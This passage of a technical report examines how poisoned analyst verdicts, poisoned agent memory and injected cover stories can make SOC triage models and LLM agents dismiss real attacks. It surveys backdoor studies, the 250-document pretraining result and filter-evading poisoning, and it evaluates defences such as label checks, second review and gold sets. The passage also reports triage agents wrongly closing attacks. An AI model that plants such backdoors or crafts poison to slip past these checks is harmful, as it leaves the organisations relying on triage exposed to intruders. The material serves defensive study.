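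Karlsen and Eilertsen wrote 1,000 synthetic alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each had a user name, a label and a line of text reporting an event, such as the discovery of a process called Mimikatz.exe (a tool for stealing passwords). To poison the data, they added 100 malicious alerts about the user Alice, labeled "benign". They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion), on the clean and the poisoned data, and tested them on another 100 malicious alerts about Alice.

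| Training | Llama: accuracy | Llama: Alice's attacks dismissed | Qwen: accuracy | Qwen: Alice's attacks dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean labels | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned labels | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

The poisoned models may have learned to ignore all attacks, not just Alice's, although Karlsen and Eilertsen call the result a perfect backdoor. The original Qwen model dismissed none of Alice's attacks and was right 17.3% of the time, as it would be if it called every alert malicious and 17.3% of the test alerts were. A model that called every alert benign would then score 82.7%, which is exactly what both poisoned models scored. The paper doesn't report how many of other users' attacks the poisoned models caught, which would show whether they ignored all attacks.

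The mix of labels makes the cruder failure plausible, because the false labels were only 9% of the data but covered 100 of the 250 malicious alerts (40%). A gold set with a few ordinary attacks would expose a model that ignores all attacks, but overall accuracy would hide the failure, since 82.7% looks like a large improvement on 18%. Similarly, the Qwen model trained on clean labels scored 86% while dismissing most of Alice's attacks.

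### 250 documents

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied how many poisoned examples an attacker needs as a language model's training data grows (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They poisoned pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text. Their models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). About 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size. According to InfoQ (2025), the backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger string.

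*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the 250 documents at about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest training run, and notes that 100 documents were generally too few. The attack still worked on the largest dataset, which was more than 40 times the size of the smallest and so diluted the poison by the same factor. The counting model suggests this is because adding clean text provides no evidence against a trigger that never occurs in clean text. The intruder in the invented example does face some opposing evidence, because six correctly labelled attacks with the same pattern stay in the window.

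The 250 poisoned documents can't be converted into a number of verdicts, because they averaged about 1,700 tokens each and a verdict is a word or two attached to an alert. Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behaviour than dismissing one kind of attack and handling the rest normally, and Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues report the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to what a SOC would do.

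Later training can weaken poison from pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), researchers planted comments in public discussions to favour one of two rival entities. When the comments made up 0.1% of the tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured entity 18.6 percentage points more often. After instruction tuning, the difference fell to 7.4 points, about 40% of the original. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training as well as with its size. But analysts' verdicts usually enter at the last stage of training, so no later training dilutes poisoned verdicts until the SOC trains the model again.

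### Reinforcement learning on correct labels

A model can get worse after retraining even if every label is right. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on alerts from a simulated company network, modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own network. The simulator creates the attacks, so the labels came from its records rather than from analysts.

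Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answer to each alert. In reinforcement learning, it answered each alert eight times, a program scored the answers against the correct label, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The model could call an alert malicious, call it benign and close it, or send it for review. Canale left ten attack types out of the training data and tested the model on 83 alerts from four of those types.

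| Training | Unseen attack types closed | Familiar attack types closed | False alarms closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass through the data | 36.1% | 10.6% | 89.3% |
| Two supervised passes | 13.3% | 2.4% | 88.7% |
| One supervised pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 43.4% to 85.5% | 13.5% to 33.5% | 94.3% to 98.7% |

All six runs made the model wrongly close more attacks of both kinds. The evidence on unseen types is narrow, because 56 of the 83 alerts concerned a single type, the use of emergency access when there was no emergency. When the training data included all the attack types, Canale's one reinforcement-learning run reduced the share of attacks wrongly closed from 27% to 16%.

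The scoring rule may explain the harm. Closing an alert earned 1 point if it was harmless and cost 1 point if it was an attack. Sending it for review earned nothing if it was harmless and half a point if it was an attack. For an alert with probability p of being an attack, the average scores are

closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

reviewing: 0.5p

so closing pays whenever p is below 40%. The SOC in the invented example closes alerts only below 5%. To match that threshold, the penalty for closing an attack would have to rise from 1 point to 18.5.

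Canale tried a penalty of 5, which should have lowered the threshold to about 15%. The share of unseen attacks that the model closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. The larger penalty didn't consistently reduce this share, partly because the training method compares each answer's score with those of the other seven answers to the same alert and divides by the spread of the scores. If the model's answers to a particular attack are all either "close" or "review", a larger penalty increases the differences and the spread by the same factor, so the change cancels out. Canale treats the scoring rule as a hypothesis because the model never gave an estimate of how likely an attack was.

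The model's stated confidence could not reveal the failure, because every example answer in the supervised stage stated a confidence of 0.9 and the model learned to state 0.9 on every alert. One of Canale's safeguards let the model close an alert only at a confidence of at least 0.9, so it blocked nothing for this model. An engineer who looked for bad verdicts after such a failure would find none.

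Another safeguard sent alerts with a high risk score or a rare, severe signal straight to analysts, regardless of the model's answers. In three simulated networks, 102 of the 127 attacks that the earlier software detected reached analysts this way. This rule would limit what a poisoned model could hide, but only if the risk score didn't come from the same poisoned verdicts.

### The recall rule in REFINE

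REFINE, the agent that Chen and colleagues built, stores verdicts as a written skill, and its recall rule accepts only a skill that catches every alert analysts escalated. Once a language model has drafted the first skill from 100 alerts of one kind, REFINE develops it in four steps:

1. Run the agent on batches of five alerts, giving priority to those where it missed an attack. A language model revises the skill up to three times for each batch.
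2. Discard any revised skill that misses an escalated alert in its batch, and test the rest on all 100 alerts.
3. After 1,000 trial judgments, choose the most accurate skill that satisfies the recall rule. If there is none, people continue to triage all the alerts.
4. Once the skill is in service, check a sample of the alerts that the agent closes. A missed attack, or a marked drop in accuracy, restarts the process with the latest alerts.

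Chen and colleagues tested REFINE on four kinds of alert from a large company's SOC, using 150 later alerts of each kind. It caught every escalated alert in three of the tests and 80.7% in the fourth. On alerts about the theft of stored passwords, its accuracy fell from 90.7% on the alerts it had learned from to 53.7% on the later ones. Most of the new errors were precautionary escalations of harmless programs it had not seen before. These errors are safer than missed threats, but they give analysts more work.

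Analysts had escalated only eight of the 100 alerts in the password-theft set, so wrongly labeling one of them "dismiss" would remove an eighth of the alerts that the recall rule protects. A single label could also affect which skill REFINE chooses. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, REFINE produced a skill that was right on 94 alerts but missed one of the eight attacks. The rule rejected it, and REFINE chose a skill that caught all eight and was right on 91.

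If an analyst had dismissed the attack that the rejected skill missed, that skill would have caught all seven alerts still labelled as attacks and been right on 95 alerts overall. The chosen skill would have dropped to 90 because it would still have escalated the dismissed alert. REFINE would therefore have deployed a skill that misses a real attack. This inference assumes that the search would have produced the same skills. Chen and colleagues assume honest labels and did not test this scenario.

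A false verdict also affects REFINE's sampling. To have enough attacks to learn from, REFINE gives priority to escalated alerts when it fills the set of 100, until they make up half. An attack with a "dismiss" verdict doesn't get that priority and may not enter the set. A wrong "escalate" does less harm, since it makes the agent send that alert, and perhaps similar ones, to a person.

Restarting with fresh alerts removes old bad labels, but it also removes correct verdicts on old attacks. If the agent has begun to close alerts from one kind of attack, new examples reach analysts only through the sample in step 4. A single correct verdict on one of these has far more effect in REFINE than in the counting model, where it barely raised the estimate. It triggers a new round, and if the alert enters the new set, every acceptable skill must catch it.

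REFINE's skills were 4,100 to 7,600 tokens long, while ACE, a rival method that keeps adding rules, produced skills of up to 58,000 tokens. But a bad rule may look sensible even in a skill short enough to read. The rejected skill relied mainly on whether a program had a valid digital signature and sat in its maker's usual folder. An engineer who didn't know about that attack would have had little reason to object. The next revisions fixed the mistake by escalating little-known programs that had a valid signature but lacked other identifying information.

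### Poisoned agent memory

Researchers have poisoned the memories of many language-model agents, mostly general assistants. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), hostile text in outside material made an assistant store an invented fact about its user. The assistant retrieved the fact in later conversations, when the hostile text was no longer present. The attack worked on versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and warnings in the assistants' instructions protected them inconsistently.

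*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents that completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly with a clean memory. Poisoned memory entries moved 55% to 67% of the agents' responses towards the attacker's goal. Entries that arrived through a software tool or another agent did more harm than those from a user's messages. Triage agents would be exposed to these more harmful entries because they read logs through tools and may share a memory with other agents.

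The design of the memory also matters. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems on 155 tasks, each spanning several sessions. All five were vulnerable, but the consequences differed widely. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), storing and retrieving information freely helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities. The study also found that existing defences against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text an agent reads) only partly cover memory poisoning.

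A false verdict would be harder to recognise than most of these attacks, because it has the same form as a true one and contains no instruction for a filter to catch. No published experiment appears to have planted false verdicts in a triage agent's memory, so the number needed is unknown. Three would be enough to mislead an agent that retrieved the five most similar past alerts and followed the majority, however large its memory. One would be enough in the repository that Jalalvand and colleagues propose, where a matching alert's stored priority overrides the model's. A real language model may reject the false verdicts after weighing them against the other evidence in the alert, or it may follow a single vivid example.

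Deleting a false entry changes the agent's behaviour from the next alert onward. To find the entry, the SOC needs a log of which entries the agent retrieved for each decision. Without that log, someone who sees a wrongly closed alert has to guess which of thousands of old verdicts influenced the decision.

### Verdicts written by a model

Triage agents' verdicts can also become training labels. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) measured how often such verdicts are wrong. They replayed recordings of a four-day attack through a working log-search system and gave agents 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of them caused by the attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same language model. The agents wrongly dismissed 40.4% to 70.2% of the attack alerts. A SOC that saved these verdicts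 as labels would have recorded 91 to 158 attack alerts as harmless.

If an agent in the invented example made such errors evenly and judged the harmless alerts correctly, the estimated share of attacks for the pattern would fall from 20% to between 6% and 12%. A counting model trained on those verdicts would still send the alerts to an analyst. But the errors were not even. When an agent's searches for related activity found nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. At that rate, the estimate for an attack that leaves no other traces would fall to 2.4% or less, and the next model would close every alert with the pattern, even though no attacker had changed a label.

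The error rates depend heavily on the test. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the results are weak evidence about other attacks. Better models should also make fewer mistakes. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models on security investigations and 135 triage cases. Newer models did much better but still had a lot of room for improvement. In one of Canale's simulations, Google's Gemini 4 closed 21 of 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack.

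Asking an agent to check its own verdict can add bad labels. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, one approach using self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Another, in which the agent answered its own checking questions, corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The researchers then built a system in which a separate agent challenges each proposed verdict and a third decides, with stricter evidence requirements for dismissing an alert. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, about seven, but sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches.

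An outsider can also try to persuade an agent to give a false verdict, as the text in the Skynet malware was meant to do. Canale used a language model to write cover stories in places that an attacker controls, such as the name of a program or the stated reason for using emergency access. One successful story presented a debugging program as part of an authorised urgent repair. A small Gemini model closed 19 of 46 attacks without a cover story, and it closed 56% of the others within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed 17% of the attacks it hadn't closed without a cover story when the attacker had one attempt, and no more when the attacker had four. The attacker saw the verdict after each attempt, which an outsider normally couldn't see.

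No published experiment appears to have retrained a triage model on an agent's verdicts for several rounds. It is therefore unknown whether the errors would grow from one model to the next, as would be expected from the feedback loop, or whether analysts' verdicts on the alerts the agent still escalates would limit them.

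## Tests of methods for finding bad labels

A SOC with 52,000 verdicts in its training window can't recheck them all by hand. Most methods for finding bad labels therefore give each stored example a suspicion score, and people review or delete the highest-scoring ones. Researchers often grade a method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad label scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

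When bad labels are rare, even a method with a high AUROC can leave many good labels to check. In the invented example, 20 of the 52,000 labels are bad. With an AUROC of 0.967, about 1,700 good labels (3.3%) would, on average, rank above each bad one.

### Disagreement with similar examples

One of the oldest checks, based on an idea from 1972, compares each label with the labels of the most similar examples. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, write the score of example i as

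d(i) = (1/k) × (number of the k nearest neighbours whose label differs from yᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label of example i. A score above 0.5 means that most of the neighbours have a different label.

Paudice and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to repair labels automatically. Their software relabels an example to match its neighbours when the share of them with the same label reaches a chosen threshold. They tested it on tumour records, handwritten digits and emails, with only 100 training examples for each. Flipping 20% of the labels made the classifier's error 2.8 to 6 times as high. The repair brought the error back close to its original level on all three datasets. Without an attack, the repair made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

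In the invented example, this repair would make the poisoning worse if the software compared alerts only by pattern. Each alert's neighbours would then be the other 129 with the same pattern. After the 20 flips, a flipped alert's label would differ from those of only six neighbours, giving it a score of 5%. The six remaining attack verdicts would each differ from 124 neighbours and score 96%, so the software would relabel them as harmless. Even before the intrusion, the 26 correct attack verdicts would each have scored 81%. The check can work here only if the software also compares details that separate the attacks from the harmless alerts, such as which program started the process.

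### Predictions from a model that has not seen the label

Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2021, compares each label with the prediction of a model that trained without it. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, describe a procedure that amounts to four steps:

1. Split the data into parts. Train a model on all parts but one, use it to predict the classes in the remaining part, and repeat until every example has a prediction.
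2. For each class, take the examples with that label and average the probability that the models gave to that class. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count an example as a likely error if its probability for a different class exceeds the threshold for that class.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels in each class are bad, and flag that many, starting with the labels the models found least likely.

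The thresholds allow for classes that are hard to predict. If alerts labelled "attack" get an average attack probability of only 30%, an attack probability of 35% is enough to make a "harmless" label seem suspect.

The intruder's flips would probably pass this check. When a model scores one flipped alert, most of the other 19 are still in its training data with their false labels, so the model gives the alert an attack probability of about 5%. Leaving out an example's own label helps find isolated errors, but not groups of similar examples mislabeled in the same way.

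Recent tests of confident learning have given very different results. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it had an AUROC between 0.967 and 0.998 on CIFAR-10 photographs with human and artificial errors, and its estimates of the error rate were 70% to 101% of the true rate. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested it on 40,000 document pages, where a human review found that 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. Confident learning estimated the rate at 2% to 6%, depending on the model, and with its default settings found less than a quarter of the bad labels. The document labels may contain consistent errors, which a model learns as if they were correct. Analysts who always misread one kind of attack would produce similar errors.

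Pickler and colleagues compared many methods on images and tables of numbers. They let each method select as many examples as there were bad labels, assumed that a specialist would correct every bad label selected, and measured the share of bad labels that remained. No method was best in every test. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) likewise cites evidence that the performance of even strong systems built on confident learning varies a lot between datasets and kinds of error. The most reliable method in Pickler's comparison averaged a model's predictions over all of its training and measured how far the strongest competing class was ahead of the given label. Such methods rely on the fact that neural networks tend to learn consistent examples early and memorise bad labels later.

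One table in the benchmark held credit card transactions, among which fraud is rare, just as attacks are rare among alerts. However, Pickler and colleagues cut the table down until a third of the transactions were fraudulent, so the result does not show how well the methods work when attacks are rare.

### Methods built for malware labels

Malware researchers have adapted these ideas to find errors in labels already collected from antivirus engines. Dolejš and colleagues instead used a three-classifier filter to screen data before it entered their training set.

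In *Differential training*, Xu, Li and Deng (2021) trained two identical neural networks and recorded how each treated every Android app at each stage of training. They then used outlier detection to pick out apps with unusual records. They report that the method found significant portions of the wrong labels and improved three malware detectors.

*MalWhiteout* applied confident learning to Android malware. According to *Mitigating Emergent Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* (2025), it reduces random label errors effectively but works less well on new malware that antivirus engines have missed. This matters in a SOC, where analysts may all fail to recognise a new attack.

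MORSE, as *MalMixer* (2024) explains, keeps the labels that a classifier is most confident about and treats all other examples as unlabelled, without trying to decide which labels are wrong. The classifier then labels a copy of each unlabelled example with 10% of the features replaced, and learns to give the same label to a copy with 20% replaced. MORSE also gives rare malware families more weight. *MalMixer* objects that random replacement largely ignores what the features mean. The same objection would apply to alerts, since changing one field, such as the destination address, can turn an attack into a harmless event.

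Any method that lets a model correct labels has trouble with rare classes. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance* that when malware families differed in size, a model's corrections were wrong more often for the rare ones. In one public dataset, the largest family has 1,530 samples and another has 14. The researchers' system gives the model's corrections very little weight for rare families and combines several models by vote. When 30% of the samples were disguised to mislead antivirus engines, the system was right on 87.1% of all samples and 78.4% of those from rare families.

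### Features that never saw the labels

Dey and Islam tested label checks against FLIP, a 2023 attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels alone. None of the training images contain the trigger, so a backdoor doesn't require stored examples that contain it. The attacker first trains models on a copy of the data with an ordinary backdoor and records how they change during training. An optimiser then searches for labels that would make a new model change in the same way when trained on the original images. The attacker makes the label changes that score highest in this search.

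On CIFAR-10, flipping 1,500 of 50,000 labels (3%) made a model classify 99.7% of truck photographs as deer when they contained the trigger, a faint wave pattern. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about three percentage points. FLIP requires a copy of the training data and a lot of computing power, and Dey and Islam tested it only on images.

To compare images, a label check needs a list of numbers that describes each one, known as its features. Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour check on the same labels and changed only the source of the features. For an attack that made the model mistake dogs for cats, the results were:

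| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The poisoned model | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 0.967 |
| The same kind of network as the poisoned model, trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The poisoned model had learned the false labels, so its features placed the relabelled images near others with the same label. The third row is a control, because a defender with correct labels wouldn't need to check them. It shows that features from a model trained on labels aren't always poor for finding bad labels.

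The researchers then deleted the most suspicious images and retrained the model. Their best check measures how much closer each image is to the average of another class than to that of its own. To limit the effect of poison on the averages, it first drops the 20% of images in each class that are farthest from the centre. Deleting 2,981 images reduced the truck attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. SPECTRE, an earlier defence that searches the poisoned model's features for outliers, reduced the rate to 1.0% but deleted 10,000 images.

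The dog attack was harder to remove. The class-average check reduced its success rate from 94.7% to 24.3%, and SPECTRE reduced it to 51.3%. Even a model trained on correct labels misclassifies 6.1% of these dogs as cats.

Dey and Islam also used five checks on the dog attack, deleting the same number of images with each. The table includes AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which is roughly the list's precision averaged over the points where bad labels appear.

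| Check, using DINOv2 features | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6% |
| Neighbour disagreement weighted by similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9% |
| Class average | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0% |
| Class average without outliers | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7% |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3% |

The two class-average checks had the lowest AUROC but produced the safest models. AUROC measures the whole ranking, which is mostly easy cases, while deletion affects only the top of the list. AUPRC was a better guide because it ranked both class-average checks first. Dey and Islam argue that AUPRC is also misleading, because within each pair of related checks, the one with the higher AUPRC left the worse model. But the gap between 23.0% and 25.7% is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so their evidence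 against AUPRC is weaker than their evidence against AUROC.

In the next test, the attacker had the defender's scoring code and chose only label flips with low scores. The class-average check, which had performed best until then, found 1.4% of the flips aimed at it, while the plain neighbour check found 58.5% of the same flips. At the same level of stealth, the attacker could place 579 flips that passed the class-average check but only five that passed the neighbour check.

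Switching to the check that the attacker had not targeted did not clearly help the retrained model. Attack success was 24.2% with the targeted check and 22.2% with the other, and three runs are too few to establish so small a difference. Deletion lowered the success rate by only four or five points, but the need to stay hidden had already lowered it by far more. This attacker only selected from flips that FLIP had proposed, so one who redesigned the attack around the check might do better.

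The best check worked better when no images could plausibly pass as the other class. Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam counted the images that could be given the other class's label without differing from most of their neighbours' labels. No truck could pass as a deer, and the check removed the backdoor in that attack. But 265 dogs could pass as the other class, and in all three attacks where such images existed, about a quarter of the triggered images still fooled the retrained model. In the invented example, all 26 attacks could pass as harmless if the software were given only their pattern.

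### Describing an alert without its verdict

Dey and Islam's results come from one set of photographs, one kind of network and one poisoning rate. Dey and Islam also warn that DINOv2 was trained on web images much like those in CIFAR-10. A SOC would need features that describe alerts as well as DINOv2's features describe photographs, and that do not depend on past verdicts.

The raw events are the obvious source of features for finding bad labels. They include the command line, the program that started it, the network ports and the time of day. A general language model that has never trained on the SOC's verdicts could turn this text into features. The investigated shares that AACT computes and the triage model's internal features would be unsuitable because a flipped verdict changes both.

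No published study appears to have tested label-independent features on analysts' verdicts. A language model might group alerts by the detection vendor's standard wording instead of by what happened. Outsiders can also shape the content of the events they send, while the attacker in FLIP could not alter the images. Evidence that arrives after the verdict, such as a report of a stolen password, is harder for an outsider to shape but exists for few alerts.

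Research on network traffic also suggests caution about methods designed for images. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in a botnet detector without changing any labels. They then tried spectral signatures, a method that looks for unusual directions in a neural network's features. The 1,000 examples it deleted included an average of 4.8 of the 714 poisoned ones. Since 0.5% of the data was poisoned, deleting 1,000 examples at random would have removed about five.

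Their own filter uses the raw features. It picks the few that most influence a simple decision tree, groups the benign examples by those features, and trains a model on the largest group together with all the malicious examples. It then repeatedly adds the groups that the model fits best and retrains, until it has accepted 80% of the groups. With boosted decision trees, deleting the remaining, suspect groups reduced attack success from 51–88% to at most 6.5%, and the F1 score stayed between 0.86 and 0.97. With a neural network, the F1 score was much lower, between 0.46 and 0.65. When the attacker used a less conspicuous trigger, 31% to 65% of the poison passed the filter used with the trees.

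This filter can delete rare but valid examples along with the poisoned ones. For a triage model, that may be the safer kind of error. If the filter deleted all 124 "harmless" verdicts on the intruder's pattern, only the six attack verdicts would remain, and the counting model would send every alert with that pattern to an analyst.

### Effect on a trusted test

A SOC can also measure a label's effect on the model. It trains the model with and without the new example, tests both versions on data known to be correct, and rejects the example if it makes the result worse. Paudice and colleagues note that this approach can be effective but scales badly, because every example needs its own training run. A full check of the invented window would take 52,000 runs.

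Testing labels one at a time would also miss the intruder's flips. If the SOC removed one flipped label from the poisoned window, the estimate would be 6/129, or 4.7%, and the model would still close the alerts. The SOC would have to remove ten flipped labels together to bring the estimate back to 5%. Testing all the verdicts that one account changed in one session as a single batch would work better and need far fewer training runs, but the trusted test must still include an attack of this kind.

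### Each analyst's reliability

If several analysts judge the same alerts, their disagreements can reveal who makes which mistakes. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. Applied to alerts, it works as follows:

1. Use the majority verdict as a first guess at the truth about each alert.
2. From these guesses, estimate how often each analyst records an attack as harmless and a harmless alert as an attack.
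3. Recalculate the probability that each alert is an attack, giving more weight to analysts with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose 20% of alerts are attacks. One analyst recognises 95% of attacks and mislabels 5% of harmless alerts. Two colleagues each recognise 60% of attacks and mislabel 10% of harmless alerts. If the first analyst records "attack" and the other two "harmless", the two possibilities have these weights:

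attack: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304

harmless: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324

The probability of an attack is therefore 48%, although a majority vote would have labelled the alert harmless.

The calculation assumes that analysts make their mistakes independently. If the connectivity check in the test by Moosmann and colleagues was a true alarm, the method would have started from a wrong majority and counted the correct answer against the three analysts who gave it. The method also needs alerts that more than one analyst has judged, and a second verdict on every alert would double the analysts' work.

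An attacker who steals an analyst's account inherits that analyst's good record, and 20 false verdicts hardly change the error rate of someone with thousands of correct ones. Attackers can also target the reliability estimates. Goldblum and colleagues cite two poisoning attacks on crowd-sensing systems, which collect data from people's phones and estimate which contributors are truthful.

### Poison designed to pass the filter

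The main objection to filtering is that an attacker can design poison to get through. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Each filter removed a different kind of example: those far from the centre of their class, those far from it along the line between the two classes, those far from their nearest neighbours, those that a model fitted badly, and those outside the main directions in which the data varied. Older attacks, whose designers had not considered such filters, all failed against them.

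The new attacks placed poisoned examples close together so that none looked isolated. Against filters that a few examples can't mislead, the attacker searched for the most harmful examples that the filter's rule would still accept. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

The attacker in these experiments had large advantages, including knowing the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. Koh and colleagues also let the attacker invent training examples, while an intruder with access only to verdicts must use the alerts already stored. They attacked linear models and automatic filters, and acknowledge that a human expert might still notice the poison. Their first idea still applies to the hypothetical case, because its 20 flipped alerts share a pattern and so support each other.

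*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) acknowledges that such attacks easily defeat filters that look for poison far from clean data. It lists defences that change the training instead, including Levine and Feizi's vote. Goldblum and colleagues add differentially private training, which limits how much a few examples can change a model, but would therefore also limit what a triage model learns from 26 genuine attacks.

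Another response is to add checks that don't depend on how the poison looks. A reviewer who reinvestigates an alert can find a false verdict no matter how well it matches its neighbours, and an attacker can't choose poison to avoid a random sample that hasn't been drawn yet. No published study appears to have measured how well such checks find poisoned verdicts in a SOC, but the work they require can be estimated with simple arithmetic.

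### Random second review

In a second review, another analyst judges a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first verdict. If 1% of closed alerts have a wrong verdict, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The SOC must therefore review 299 alerts, or about 12 a week over 26 weeks. As a rule of thumb, the sample size is three divided by the error rate. If the second analyst recognises only 80% of the errors, the SOC must review 373 alerts. Even if 299 reviews find no errors, up to 1% of the verdicts could still be wrong, or 520 in a window of 52,000.

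A sample of 300 verdicts from the whole window would probably miss the intruder. On average it would include less than one alert with the chosen pattern, and it would have an 11% chance of including any of the 20 flipped verdicts. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 7,200 reviews. If the SOC sampled the pattern's 124 "harmless" verdicts separately, 16 reviews would give the same chance, because 20 of the 124 are wrong.

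Separate sampling takes few reviews only if the SOC knows which patterns to check. The window has room for 400 patterns of this size, and 16 reviews of each would total 6,400. But the SOC can start with the patterns where a missed attack would do the most harm, or where verdicts have recently changed. One confirmed error also gives investigators a starting point for tracing others.

### Planted alerts and gold sets

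The SOC creates planted alerts by staging harmless test attacks, so it knows the correct verdicts in advance. If the analysts on duty don't know about the tests, the alerts measure how often analysts would give real attacks the wrong verdict.

Planted alerts can also reveal tampering with old verdicts if the SOC keeps the correct answers where analysts' accounts can't reach them. Suppose one of the 26 attacks in the window, chosen at random, was a planted test. The intruder flips 20 of the 26 verdicts, so the chance that the planted one changes is 77%. With two planted tests, the chance that at least one changes is 95%. An intruder who can tell which alerts are tests could avoid changing their verdicts.

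A gold set tests the model instead of the analysts, and recall on it has to be reported separately for each type of attack. If five of the 1,000 attacks in the set have the intruder's pattern, a model that misses all five loses only half a percentage point of overall recall, which is easy to overlook.

One example is enough to expose a model that always misses an attack, but finding a model that misses only some attacks takes more. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 10% of attacks of one type, the SOC must test it on 29 examples and see no misses. The invented pattern produces only 26 attacks in half a year, and the gold set can't share examples with the training data. Most of the gold set's examples of rare attacks would therefore have to come from staged tests.

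Severi and colleagues point out that security data need expensive expert analysis, while photographs are relatively cheap to check. They retrained a poisoned network on a small trusted set. A set containing 1% of the data was too small to remove the backdoor, and even 10% did not fully remove it.

A trusted set can also help choose the threshold for a label check. In Dey and Islam's dog attack, the fixed 0.5 threshold caught 67.7% of the flips. A threshold chosen with 1,000 trusted examples caught 81.9% when the defender accepted false alarms on 5% of the good labels, but only 38.8% when the defender accepted them on 2%. In a window of 52,000 verdicts, a 5% false alarm rate would mean reviewing about 2,600 good verdicts.

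### Sudden changes by account or alert type

The intruder's flips are hard to find one by one but easy to spot as a group. One account changes many old verdicts in a single session, all in the same direction and on the same pattern. The share of that pattern's verdicts that say "attack" then falls sharply. An alarm on any of these signs could stop the retraining until someone has reviewed the changes. This requires a log that records every change and that the intruder can't edit.

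An intruder who changed one verdict a week would not trigger an alarm for sudden changes. To catch slow changes, the SOC could also keep a copy of the old verdicts and compare each pattern's current share of attacks with its share six months earlier.

An alarm that fires when a pattern stops receiving attack verdicts can catch slow drift from honest mistakes. If a pattern produces an average of one attack a week at random times, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in three weeks. With 400 such patterns, an alarm set to fire after three weeks without an attack verdict would be firing for about 20 of them at any given time, even if analysts made no mistakes. An alarm set to six weeks would be firing for about one. In the earlier example, where an analyst starts to misread every attack on a pattern, the six-week alarm would fire after six weeks, while the model would take 20 weeks to start closing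 the alerts.

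## Tracing a model's error to the training examples behind it

Tracing starts from a known mistake, such as an alert that the triage model closed but that was part of an attack, whereas a SOC can check for bad labels before anything has gone wrong. For each training example, the investigator asks whether the model would still have closed the alert had it been trained without that example.

### Absent labels and corrected labels

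After the intruder's 20 changes, the counting model estimates the chance of an attack at 6/130, or 4.62%, just under the 5% limit. Removing any one changed verdict raises the estimate to 6/129, or 4.65%, and the model still closes the alert, so an investigator who tested the 20 verdicts one at a time would clear all of them. Removing all 20 together raises the estimate to 6/110, or 5.45%, and the alert goes to an analyst.

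The test can't separate false verdicts from correct ones either. The counting model treats all 124 "harmless" verdicts on the pattern alike, so removing a correct one has the same effect as removing a false one. Tracing therefore narrows the search from 52,000 labels to 124, of which 104 are correct. To find the other 20, the investigator needs information that the model never used, such as who changed each label and when.

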